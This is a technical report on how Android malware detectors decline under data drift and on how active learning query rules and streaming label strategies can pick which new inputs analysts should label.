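# Active Learning and Classification with Rejection as Defences Against Classifier Decline Under Drift

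## Drift and how a classifier's decline is measured

Active learning and classification with rejection are two methods for keeping a machine-learning classifier useful after its inputs have come to differ from its training data. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a few classes, such as spam or ordinary mail. Developers train it on labelled examples, then deploy it on unlabelled inputs, where its error rate usually rises with time. In active learning, people label a few well-chosen new inputs and the developers retrain the classifier on them. In classification with rejection, the classifier makes no prediction on uncertain inputs, and people handle those instead. Both methods require human effort, and judging whether that effort is worthwhile requires knowing how fast a classifier declines without it, which is easy to measure badly.

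Most of the careful evidence comes from malware detection, largely because malware researchers have dated data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however it is split. Most security benchmarks lack a usable time axis. Android apps are an exception because AndroZoo, a public archive, holds millions of dated apps.

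Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) trained an Android malware detector on apps from 2014 and tested it, unchanged, on apps from 2015 to the end of 2018. The experiment appears in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, a framework for testing malware classifiers over time. They sampled 259,230 apps from AndroZoo, about a tenth of them malicious, and labelled them using VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus engines. They treated apps with no detections as harmless and apps with four or more as malicious, and excluded those in between.

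One of the detectors was Drebin, which turns an app into a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for permission to read contacts or contains a particular API call (a request to the operating system). Training gives each feature a weight $w_i$, and a new app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$. Apps that score above a threshold are classified as malware. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also misclassifies more harmless apps. The weights and threshold stay fixed after training, while apps continue to change.

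### Three kinds of drift

Here $x$ is an app's features and $y$ is its correct label. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) sorts drift by which probability changes.

The distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, can change, which is usually called covariate shift. New Android versions add some API calls and retire others, so apps from 2017 contain features that were rare or absent in 2014, even if the correct label for each feature list has not changed.

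The class frequencies, $P(y)$, can change while each class looks the same as before. This is label shift. Suppose malware rises from 10% of new apps to 20%, and a certain feature pattern occurs in 9% of malicious apps and 1% of harmless ones. An app with that pattern is malicious half the time before the rise and about 69% of the time after it, so a threshold that made sense before is now too lenient.

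Finally, in concept shift, the correct label for the same input can change, which means that $P(y \mid x)$ changes. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family (a group of closely related variants) whose features, as the detector records them, look just like those of harmless apps. An app with those features was safe to install in 2014, but one with the same features may be malware two years later, and the detector cannot distinguish the two from the features alone. The three kinds can overlap, since the label-shift calculation above also changed $P(y \mid x)$.

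Security papers commonly call all three kinds "concept drift". Barbero and colleagues do so knowingly, because in practice it is extremely hard to tell how much of a classifier's error comes from each kind. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, uses the phrase more narrowly, primarily for a changed relation between the inputs and the target. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, by Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), uses "dataset shift" as the umbrella term. This report uses "drift" for all three kinds and "concept shift" for changed labels alone.

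A change in the inputs can be measured without labels, but a pure concept shift can't be detected until someone checks what the apps actually do. Barbero and colleagues attribute malware drift to attackers, who profit from evading detection. That is surely a large part of the cause, but ordinary software development contributes too. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of Android apps from each later year up to 2025 with those from 2013, and found that the harmless apps had changed more than the malicious ones.

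### Counting errors when most inputs are harmless

Accuracy, the share of apps classified correctly, is close to useless for a detector like this. If 100 of a month's 1,000 new apps are malicious, a program that labels every app benign is 90% accurate but detects none of the malware.

Two other measures look only at the class of interest. Let TP be the number of malicious apps the detector flags, FP the harmless apps it flags, and FN the malicious apps it misses. Then

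$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of samples flagged as malware that are malware, and recall is the share of malware that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

Suppose that early in 2015 a month's 1,000 apps include 100 malicious ones. The detector flags 80 apps, of which 60 are malicious, so its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 about 0.67. Two years later, in a month with the same numbers of malicious and benign apps, it flags 50, of which 30 are malicious. Recall has halved to 0.30 and F1 has dropped to 0.40, but accuracy has fallen only from 94% to 91%, which few people would notice on a dashboard.

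A detector in use for four years has 48 such monthly F1 values. To compare detectors, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in the original *TESSERACT*, condensed the series into one number, the area under time or AUT:

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac12 m_1+m_2+\cdots+m_{N-1}+\tfrac12 m_N}{N-1}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of test periods and $m_k$ is the chosen measure, such as F1, in period $k$. Averaging each pair of neighbouring months and then averaging the results gives the same number. For monthly F1 values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the pairs give 0.7 and 0.5, so the AUT is 0.6. The first and last months count half as much as the others, so the AUT can differ from a plain average. The two agree in this example only because the decline is even. If F1 had dropped to 0.4 in the second month and stayed there, the AUT would be 0.50 and the plain average 0.53. A detector with perfect F1 in every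 month has an AUT of 1.

AUT does not show whether a classifier's performance rose or fell. A detector that declines through monthly values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 has the same AUT, 0.6, as one that improves from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8. Kan and colleagues therefore compute AUT over shorter windows as well. Drebin's AUT was 0.50 for the whole of 2015–2018, but its yearly values were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39.

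### Why random splits hide the decline

The standard way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the labelled data, train on one part and test on the rest. In tenfold cross-validation, researchers split the shuffled data into ten parts and use each part once as the test set. This method is sound if future inputs will resemble past ones, but when the data drift, it lets the classifier train on examples newer than some of those it is tested on. A malware family that first appeared in 2016, for example, will have members in both the training and test parts, so the detector is tested on a family it has already trained on. A detector deployed at the end of 2014 would have had no examples of that family in its training data.

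Pendlebury and colleagues compared cross-validation with testing in time order on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Under tenfold cross-validation, Drebin reached an F1 of 0.91, and MaMaDroid, a detector based on patterns of function calls in an app, reached 0.83. When both were trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on the next two years in order, Drebin's F1 fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

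This and similar comparisons led to three constraints for a fair test. The first is that every training example must be older than every test example. Other researchers had already proposed this constraint, but it is not enough by itself.

The second constraint is that, within each test period, malicious and harmless apps must come from the same window of time. Researchers have often collected the two classes from different sources, with malware from an older archive and harmless apps from a current store. A classifier can then do well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by detecting an API call that did not exist when the malware was written. In the 2018 experiments, mismatched windows raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 and doubled MaMaDroid's. In the larger dataset of Kan and colleagues, the same mistake lowered Drebin's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30. A mismatch can therefore bias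 the score in either direction, because the score then depends on something other than whether apps are malicious.

The third constraint is a realistic class ratio in the test data. Precision depends on how many harmless apps are in the test, since each one could raise a false alarm, while recall depends only on the malware. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on 2014 data that were 90% malware and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016. With 10% malware in the test set, its F1 was 0.30. When they discarded harmless apps until malware made up 90% of the test set, F1 rose to 0.96 on the same malware.

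Their figure of 10% for Android is roughly in the middle of estimates ranging from 6%, according to one company's own data, to 18.8% for AndroZoo. Kan and colleagues kept it for 2014–2018 but warn against treating it as a universal benchmark. The constraint applies only to the test set, so developers may train on whatever mix works best.

### How fast untouched detectors decline

Pendlebury and colleagues applied all three constraints when they compared Drebin, MaMaDroid and a neural network that uses Drebin's features. They trained each classifier on data from 2014, then tested it over the next 24 months without updating it.

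| Detector | AUT of F1 | AUT of precision | AUT of recall | Malicious apps missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 3,851 | 965 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 5,689 | 274 |
| Neural network | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 3,291 | 968 |

The order is nearly the reverse of what the original publications suggest. MaMaDroid had the best published F1, up to 0.99, in a test where 86% of the apps were malware, but it came last by a wide margin here.

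When these detectors raised an alarm, they were still right about three times in four, averaged over the period, but their recall fell as they classified new malware as harmless. Some of that loss comes from where the boundary between the classes lies, which developers can adjust. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained MaMaDroid on a 2014 set that was half malware, its AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. The same kind of adjustment helped Drebin much less, raising its AUT from 0.58 to 0.62. Over four years, in the later experiments of Kan and colleagues, Drebin gained almost nothing (0.50 to 0.51). Moving the boundary is worth trying first because it requires no new labels, but it does not restore Drebin's lost performance.

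The neural network's lead did not last either. Over the four years to 2018, its AUT was 0.49 and Drebin's was 0.50. It scored higher than Drebin in the second year and lower in the other three.

The decline is also uneven. Drebin's quarterly AUT stayed at 0.74 or 0.75 for the first nine months of 2015, then fell to 0.31 by early 2017. It rose to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and dropped to 0.14 in the fourth. Nobody had retrained Drebin, so the recovery must have come from changes in the apps. One possible cause is old malware coming back into circulation, which antivirus companies do see. A good quarter is therefore weak evidence that a detector's decline has ended.

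Datasets covering longer periods show a similar decline. Kamol and colleagues trained six kinds of model on apps from 2013. Using features like Drebin's, the models had an average F1 between 0.88 and 0.92 on apps from 2014, between 0.39 and 0.44 on 2016–2017, and between 0.28 and 0.36 on 2018–2025, with wide swings from year to year. These figures may well overstate performance in practice, because the dataset has a larger share of malware than many real streams of apps. The same is true of *LAMDA* (2025), a related benchmark of over a million apps, about 37% of them malicious.

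On McNdroid, Kamol and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, the chance that a random malicious app scores higher than a random harmless one. It fell far less than F1, from about 0.98 in 2014 to between 0.80 and 0.85 in 2018–2025. The old scores still rank apps tolerably well, so part of the fall in F1 comes from a threshold that no longer fits. But with one malicious app in ten, a ranking this imprecise would probably give a mediocre F1 at any threshold.

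### How far to trust the numbers

Two experiments can meet all three constraints and still not be comparable. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) used two well-known Android datasets that meet the constraints and cover the same years, 2014 to 2018. Five detectors all did better on one dataset than on the other. Drebin's one-year AUT, for example, averaged 0.88 on the easier dataset and 0.72 on the harder one.

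The datasets differed in ways that the constraints do not cover. In the easier one, an app counted as malware only if 15 antivirus engines flagged it, against four in the other, which may have left out the subtler cases. The easier dataset also took most of its malware from one archive and nearly all its harmless apps from Google Play. Chow and colleagues tested the effect of taking malware and harmless apps from different sources. They trained Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other markets, and it reached an F1 of 0.90 on a test set built the same way. When they swapped the sources in the test set, F1 fell to 0.08, because Drebin had largely learned to recognise which market an app came from.

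AUT also depends on the training year. On the harder dataset, Drebin's AUT for the following year ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 across training years, with a standard deviation of 0.06, the same as the gap between Drebin and the neural network in the table above. Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test from several starting years and reporting the mean and the spread. Until more researchers do so, a gap of a few hundredths between two methods is weak evidence that one is better, though a fall from 0.91 to 0.58 is still solid evidence of decline.

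It is less certain how far these findings apply beyond Android. Kan and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Windows programs and PDF files and found much less drift in both. For Windows programs, they trained on the first three months of 2017 and tested on the next 21 months, and the AUT was 0.80. For PDF files, they trained on four weeks of 2012 and tested on the next ten, and the AUT was 0.97. They attribute this to Windows changing more slowly than Android and the PDF format hardly changing at all.

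That is plausible, but the PDF result supports it only weakly. Drebin also held steady for its first nine months, so a ten-week test would have shown no decline there either. The Windows test is long enough to be informative, and recall dropped noticeably at the start of 2018, when the makers of the dataset had deliberately added malware that was harder to detect. However, about 37% of the Windows files were malicious, which makes a high F1 easier to reach than at Android's 10%, and only files with 40 or more detections counted as malicious. Windows malware probably does drift more slowly, but how much more slowly is unknown.

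When a detector declines as Drebin did, active learning recovers performance by retraining on new labels, but analysts must examine the chosen apps before each retraining. Classification with rejection reduces coverage, the share of apps that get a verdict, and someone must review the rejected apps in quarantine.

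## How active learning picks which inputs to label

Suppose a company's malware detector meets 5,000 new apps a month and its analysts can examine 50 of them. A query rule decides which 50. The usual way to apply such a rule is a loop that runs once a month or once a quarter. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, describe it in roughly these steps:

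1. The developers train a classifier on all the labelled apps they have.
2. A batch of new, unlabelled apps arrives, and the classifier gives each one a probability of being malware.
3. The query rule computes a score for every app in the batch and ranks the apps by it.
4. Analysts label the top $k$ apps, where $k$ is the label budget.
5. The developers add those $k$ apps to the training set, retrain, and use the new classifier on the next batch.

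Each batch is used to test the current classifier before it supplies new labels, so the training data are always older than the test data. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, ran the loop monthly with budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 apps. As is common in this research, they used VirusTotal's later verdicts instead of analysts' labels, and trained the classifier only on the verdicts for apps that the query rule had selected.

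The loop is adapted from an older design in which the learner queries inputs one at a time from a fixed, unlabelled pool. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) illustrates the potential gain from active learning with 400 artificial points from two overlapping classes. A classifier trained on 30 random points was 70% accurate, because most of those points lay far from the boundary between the classes. One trained on 30 points chosen near its own decision boundary was 90% accurate.

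Active learning for neural networks queries inputs in batches because querying one at a time is impractical. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that each query would require a full retraining and that a single extra example has almost no measurable effect on a large network. Drift adds another difference from the older design, because the classifier that ranks this month's apps was trained on earlier months, and the retrained classifier will classify next month's apps, not the rest of this month's.

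### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest query rules, and probably the most widely used, pick the inputs on which the classifier is least sure. Let $p(c\mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to class $c$ for input $x$, and let $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ be the most likely and second most likely classes. Three measures of uncertainty are common:

$$\text{least-confident: } 1-p(\hat y_1\mid x)$$

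$$\text{margin: } p(\hat y_1\mid x)-p(\hat y_2\mid x)$$

$$\text{entropy: } H(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x)$$

Least-confident and entropy sampling query the inputs with the highest values, and margin sampling queries those with the lowest.

With two classes the choice between them makes no difference. If $p$ is the probability of malware, the least-confident score is $1-\max(p,1-p)$ and the margin is $|2p-1|$. Both depend only on how far $p$ is from 0.5, and so does the entropy. Here are five apps with invented probabilities, using logarithms to base 2 for the entropy:

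| App | Probability of malware | Least-confident | Margin | Entropy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 2 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 3 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 4 |
| E | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 5 |

With a budget of two, analysts would label A and B under any of the three rules. The formulas rank two-class probabilities identically, so the three rules gave identical results for a linear classifier in the experiments of Minnei and colleagues. For a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees), F1 ranged from 0.763 to 0.785 across the rules at a 1% budget. This spread presumably comes from tied scores and the randomness in training a forest, which suggests that differences this large between query rules can arise by chance.

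A detector like Drebin outputs a weighted sum, not a probability, so Minnei and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert the sum into a probability. Probabilities near 0.5 are near the decision boundary only if the threshold is 0.5. If a company raises its threshold to 0.8 to reduce false alarms, these formulas will still pick apps near 0.5 for analysts to label, even though those apps are no longer near the boundary.

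With three classes the rules can disagree completely. Suppose a classifier distinguishes harmless apps, adware and trojans:

| App | Harmless | Adware | Trojan | Least-confident | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 1.07 |
| Q | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | **1.52** |
| R | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 | **0.55** | 0.04 | 1.44 |

If analysts can label only one app, margin sampling selects P, entropy sampling selects Q and least-confident sampling selects R. The least-confident score uses only the top probability. The margin uses the top two, but Ko (2016) points out in *Active Learning* that this still leaves out much of the distribution when there are many classes. Entropy uses all the probabilities, which does not always help. An app that is certainly malware but could belong to any of ten families has high entropy, yet its label would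 do little to improve a detector that only has to separate malware from harmless apps. For such a detector, it makes more sense to add up the probabilities of the malware classes first. P then has a 0.50 chance of being malicious, Q 0.52 and R 0.55, so P is the most uncertain and the one to label.

### Batches of near-duplicates

All of these formulas score each input separately, so when analysts label several at a time, the top-scoring inputs may be near-duplicates. For example, a month's apps might include 40 slightly altered copies of a new adware app, with malware probabilities between 0.47 and 0.53, 15 apps from a new trojan family near 0.40, and 20 harmless games built with an unfamiliar toolkit near 0.65. If analysts can label only ten apps, uncertainty sampling picks ten adware copies. The first label is valuable, but the other nine add almost nothing, and the classifier starts the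 next month no better at classifying the trojans or games.

*Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem for neural networks in general. One label might resolve the uncertainty about a whole group of similar inputs, yet the rule selects the entire group. Labelling one input at a time would avoid this, because retraining after the first label would lower the scores of the others. Batch rules need a substitute for that retraining, and they usually require variety within the batch.

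### Rules that seek variety

CoreSet, the rule that Sener and Savarese proposed, ignores uncertainty and spreads the labels out. It starts from the set $S$ of apps that already have labels and repeatedly adds the unlabelled app that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in $S$:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x\in U\setminus S}\;\min_{z\in S}\;\lVert x-z\rVert .$$

$U$ is the new batch, and the distance is between feature vectors or between embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent its inputs internally. For example, if the labelled apps are at 0 on a line and the new ones are at 1, 2, 6, 6.1 and 10, the method first picks the app at 10. The app at 6 is then 4 away from its nearest labelled neighbour, the largest gap left, so the method picks it next. Its near-duplicate at 6.1 is now only 0.1 from a labelled app, so the third pick is the app at 2. The three picks shrink the largest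 gap, or covering radius, from 10 to 4 to 2 to 1.

A theorem by Sener and Savarese supports this. For a network that fits its labelled examples perfectly, the average loss (the penalty that training tries to minimise) over the whole pool is at most a constant times the covering radius, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. A new label improves this guarantee only if it reduces the radius. But the proof assumes that all the data come from one distribution and that similar inputs have similar label probabilities. Drift violates the first assumption. Concept shift also makes old labels misleading, because an app from 2014 still counts as covering the region around it even when its label is outdated.

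A more common weakness of CoreSet is that the farthest app is often just an unusual one. With yes-or-no features like Drebin's, the squared distance between two apps is the number of features on which they differ. A huge app with hundreds of rare features is therefore far from all the others, so CoreSet picks it early, even if the classifier already gets it right.

CLUE picks inputs that differ from one another and that the classifier is uncertain about. Prabhu, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *Active Domain Adaptation via Clustering Uncertainty-weighted Embeddings*, designed it for image classifiers that move from one kind of picture to another, such as from clip art to sketches. They argue that neither criterion is enough alone after such a shift. The classifier's probabilities may no longer be reliable, and nobody can check them without labels from the new domain. Choosing inputs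 only for variety wastes labels on regions where the old classifier still works.

CLUE divides the unlabelled inputs into as many clusters as there are labels to spend. It uses k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each input to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its inputs. CLUE weights that average by entropy:

$$\mu_k=\frac{\sum_{x\in X_k}H(x)\,\phi(x)}{\sum_{x\in X_k}H(x)} ,$$

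where $X_k$ is the $k$-th cluster and $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of $x$. If a cluster has one input at 0 with entropy 0.2 and one at 10 with entropy 0.8, its centre is at 8 instead of 5. People then label the input nearest to each centre. In the example of the adware copies, splitting 40 nearly identical apps into several clusters would hardly reduce the distances to the centres, so they would probably share one cluster and receive one label. Choosing the input nearest the centre also tends to exclude outliers.

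The version of CLUE that Minnei and colleagues use for malware may behave differently from the original. Under their formula, an app qualifies if its entropy multiplied by its distance from the centre exceeds a threshold. This favours apps far from the centre, although they describe the rule in words as selecting the nearest ones. Their results may therefore not apply to the original CLUE.

BADGE, from Ash and colleagues, starts from a different idea of usefulness: a label is worth having if training on it would change the network a lot. Training moves a network's weights along the gradient of the loss, so the length of the gradient indicates the size of the change. Computing the gradient requires the label, which nobody has yet, so BADGE uses the class that the network predicts, $\hat y$. For the weights of the last layer, the part of the gradient that belongs to class $i$ is

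$$g_i(x)=\bigl(p(i\mid x)-\mathbb 1[\hat y=i]\bigr)\,z(x),$$

where $z(x)$ is the output of the layer before it and $\mathbb 1[\hat y=i]$ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. Together these parts form the input's gradient embedding. With two classes its length is $\sqrt2\,(1-p_{\max})\lVert z(x)\rVert$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the predicted class. An app classified with probability 0.55 thus has an embedding 22.5 times as long as one classified with probability 0.98, if $z$ has the same length for both. Ash and colleagues proved that the predicted label always gives the shortest gradient of any possible label, so BADGE never overstates the change.

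BADGE chooses a batch with k-means++ seeding, a method for finding starting points for k-means. It picks inputs one after another at random, each with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest input already picked. Uncertain inputs are favoured because they have long embeddings, which tend to be far from the others. Once BADGE has chosen one adware copy, copies with almost the same embedding have almost no chance of being picked. However, the formula implies that the embedding changes sign when the predicted class changes, so two copies with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are far apart. BADGE may well select one from each side of the boundary, though labelling two of the 40 copies is still much better than labelling ten.

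A random forest has no gradients, so Minnei and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier as a stand-in to compute the embeddings. BADGE performed best overall in their comparison, particularly with small labelling budgets.

### Estimating the improvement directly

Uncertainty and variety are both proxies. What the developers want is a lower error rate after retraining, and one family of query rules tries to estimate exactly that. Roy and McCallum, in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, worked out a version for classifying documents. For every unlabelled input $x$, their algorithm does the following:

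1. Add $x$ to the training set with one of its possible labels and retrain the classifier.
2. Estimate the new classifier's error on the other unlabelled inputs from how uncertain its predictions are.
3. Repeat for each other possible label, and average the estimates, weighting each label by its probability under the current classifier.

People then label the input whose label is expected to leave the classifier with the lowest error. This avoids a typical failure of uncertainty sampling, which is to choose outliers whose labels don't help classify most other inputs.

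With 5,000 apps and two classes, choosing a single app takes 10,000 retrainings, or about a week at one minute each. Choosing a batch takes far more, because the value of a label depends on which others come with it. *Estimating Optimal Active Learning via Model Retraining Improvement* (2015) calculates how much computation is needed to treat whole batches as candidates. There are $\binom{n}{r}$ ways to choose $r$ inputs from $n$, and each batch has $c^r$ possible labellings when there are $c$ classes. For ten apps out of 5,000, that means more than $10^{30}$ candidate batches with 1,024 labellings each.

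Roy and McCallum made their rule practical by using naive Bayes, a classifier built from word counts. Adding one document changes only a few counts, and a few hundred documents are enough to estimate the error. Support vector machines, another type of classifier, can also be updated quickly after one new example, but repeatedly retraining deep neural networks takes too much computation. Minnei and colleagues tested a similar rule, which estimates the gain in average precision (a measure of how well the scores rank malware above harmless apps). They had to leave it out of their experiments on 1.5 million Windows files because it retrains the classifier for every candidate.

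Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction*, found a way to avoid retraining. They run the same neural network many times with different random parts switched off, to get slightly different classifiers. Then they check whether the predictions for a candidate and for other inputs vary together across these classifiers. For example, one classifier might give both a candidate and another app a malware probability of 0.9, while a second gives both 0.1, so the average for each app is 0.5. If the candidate turns out to be malware, the first classifier is probably the better one, and the other app's probability rises to 0.82. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.68. If both classifiers had instead given the candidate 0.5, uncertainty sampling would rank it the same, but its label would not show which classifier is better, and the other app's probability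 would stay at 0.5.

Mussmann and colleagues' main score adds up these effects over a separate set of unlabelled inputs, $\text{Score}(x_i)=-\sum_j H(Y_j\mid Y_i)$, where $Y_i$ is the candidate's unknown label and the $Y_j$ are those of the other inputs. Developers can fill that set with the kind of data the classifier will face, which makes the score attractive under drift. In image tests, its advantage over a rule that only seeks information about the network's weights was largest when the initial training data came from a different distribution than the candidates and test images. However, the candidates and test images always shared a distribution, whereas a malware detector has to work on next month's apps, which nobody can collect in advance.

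### The pseudo-loss score

Chen and colleagues built a query rule for drifting malware. They train an encoder, a neural network that turns each app into an embedding, to arrange apps by similarity. Two harmless apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should lie within a distance $m$ of each other. Two apps from the same malware family should be as close as possible, and a malicious app should be at least $2m$ from any harmless one. Every pair that violates these distances adds to the training loss. A second network takes the embedding and predicts whether the app is malware.

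Such a training loss requires the true label, which a new app lacks. As with BADGE, the solution is to use the predicted label instead, which is where the name "pseudo-loss" comes from. The score for a new app takes four steps:

1. Compute the app's embedding and its predicted label.
2. Find a fixed number of its nearest neighbours in the training set, whose labels are already available.
3. Divide the neighbours into a set $P$, whose labels match the app's predicted label, and a set $N$, whose labels do not.
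4. Calculate the loss that the app would cause if the predicted label were right.

In symbols, with $d_j$ for the distance to neighbour $j$ and $f(x)$ for the predicted probability of malware,

$$\hat L(x)=\frac1{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}\max(0,\,d_j-m)+\frac1{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\max(0,\,2m-d_j)-\lambda\log\max\bigl(f(x),1-f(x)\bigr).$$

The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, ranks apps in the same order as least-confident sampling. The first two terms are new. They are large if the app is far from neighbours that supposedly share its class, or close to neighbours that supposedly do not.

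Suppose $m=1$ and an app from a new malware family lands between the two classes and is predicted to be malicious. Its malicious neighbours are at distances 1.2 and 1.4 and its harmless ones at 1.1 and 1.3. The first term is the average of 0.2 and 0.4, or 0.3, and the second is the average of 0.9 and 0.7, or 0.8. Their sum is 1.1, so the app ranks high. If a new variant of a known family instead has only malicious neighbours, all within 0.4, both terms are zero and analysts never see the app. This is intended, because the classifier will probably label the variant correctly anyway. Chen and colleagues show real examples of both cases, with a high score for a sample from the new family umpay and low scores for two drifted samples from the known family fakeinst.

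The advantage over plain uncertainty sampling is that an app can score high even when the classifier is confident about it. An app with a malware probability of 0.99 still ranks high if most of its close neighbours are harmless, or if even its nearest neighbours are far away. But the score depends on the encoder. If the encoder places a new malware family among the harmless apps, the classifier predicts "harmless", the neighbours are harmless too, and the score is close to zero. An earlier kind of encoder put half the samples of one new family in or near the harmless region. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added the rule that different malware families should lie fairly close together, which worked in the example they plot.

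The score also does not make a batch more varied. Analysts label the apps with the highest scores, so 40 copies of one new app could still fill a batch.

### When a high score leads to a useful label

All these rules assume that labels for high-scoring inputs would improve the classifier. Uncertainty sampling needs the classifier to be roughly right everywhere except near its boundary, as Settles says explicitly about the 400-point example. The assumption can fail even without drift. The lecture slides *active learning* describe data in four groups that hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the inputs. A learner that always queries the point nearest its boundary ends up with an error rate of 5%, however many more labels it gets, although 2.5% is achievable. If the early labels misrepresent a group far from the boundary, queries near the boundary will not correct the error.

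A bad classifier therefore tends to select uninformative inputs to label. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, analysed this for linear classifiers when part of a label budget goes to random inputs and the rest to inputs near the boundary of the classifier trained on them. With too few random labels, the first classifier was so poor that the inputs it selected were hardly informative, but with too many, few labels were left for inputs near the boundary. They found the same trade-off in diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Their data do not drift, but in the monthly loop last month's classifier selects the inputs, and its selections are worse the more it has declined.

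Whether the assumption holds under drift depends on the kind of drift and on where it occurs. These rules work best under covariate shift, when new apps have unfamiliar features. Such apps often fall between the classes, where uncertainty sampling finds them, or far from all earlier apps, where CoreSet and the pseudo-loss can find them. Their labels are informative because the training set contains no similar apps. However, uncertainty sampling misses a new group of apps if the classifier confidently puts them in the wrong class.

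Active learning can reveal only part of a label shift. In the earlier example, malware became more common, and the malicious share of apps with a certain feature pattern rose from 50% to about 69%. A classifier trained before the change would score those apps at 0.5, so uncertainty sampling would query many of them, and the labels would reveal the new proportion. A rule that seeks variety would tend to label one or two and skip the rest as duplicates, which hides the change. Neither batch shows how common malware has become overall, because neither rule chooses apps at random. A small random sample is better for estimating that, and moving the classifier's threshold may then be enough.

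Under concept shift, the assumption holds only where the classifier was already unsure. If the correct labels change for apps near the decision boundary, analysts will see some of those apps and their new labels will correct the old ones. But if an app looks like thousands of harmless ones and is now malicious, the classifier gives it a low probability of being malicious, its neighbours are harmless, and it is close to examples that already have labels. Uncertainty sampling, CoreSet and the pseudo-loss would all rank it near the bottom, and analysts would find the error only if they labelled the app for some other reason.

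## Choosing labels from a continuous stream

In the monthly loop, a query rule can compare all of a month's apps before analysts label any of them. Other classifiers receive inputs one at a time, and the decision to request a label often can't wait. A network operator may have no room to store traffic for later labelling, and a vineyard manager who needs to know how much cold the vines can survive today has to take samples today. The rule must therefore decide whether to request a label for each input before later ones arrive. It must also spread a limited number of labels over the stream, because requesting them too readily leaves none for when the data drift, and being too selective leaves some unused.

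### Five strategies

In *Active learning with drifting streaming data*, Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014) developed strategies for choosing which labels to request from a stream under drift. These build on two simple strategies, requesting labels at random and requesting them when the classifier's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Confidence is the probability of the most likely class, $c(x)=p(\hat y_1\mid x)$.

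| Strategy | When it asks for a label |
|---|---|
| Random | With a fixed probability, equal to the label budget |
| Fixed threshold | When $c(x)$ is below a constant $\theta$ |
| Variable threshold | When $c(x)$ is below $\theta$, which moves after every decision |
| Randomised threshold | When $c(x)$ is below $\theta$ times a random number close to 1 |
| Split stream | At random for a random share of the inputs, by variable threshold for the rest |

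A fixed threshold is hard to set. If the classifier grows more confident, few inputs fall below the threshold and labels go unspent. If drift makes it unsure about everything, the budget is gone within hours. The variable threshold corrects itself by a small step $s$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\begin{cases}\theta(1-s) & \text{after asking}\\ \theta(1+s) & \text{after not asking.}\end{cases}$$

Here are six inputs with invented confidences, a starting threshold of 0.80 and a large step of 0.1 to make the movement visible:

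| Input | Confidence | Threshold before | Ask? | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | no | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.88 | yes | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.79 | yes | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.71 | no | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.78 | no | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.86 | yes | 0.78 |

A fixed threshold of 0.80 would have selected inputs 3 and 4. The variable threshold skipped input 4 because it had just selected two inputs, then selected input 6, on which the classifier was more confident. Such reversals are milder with a step of 0.01.

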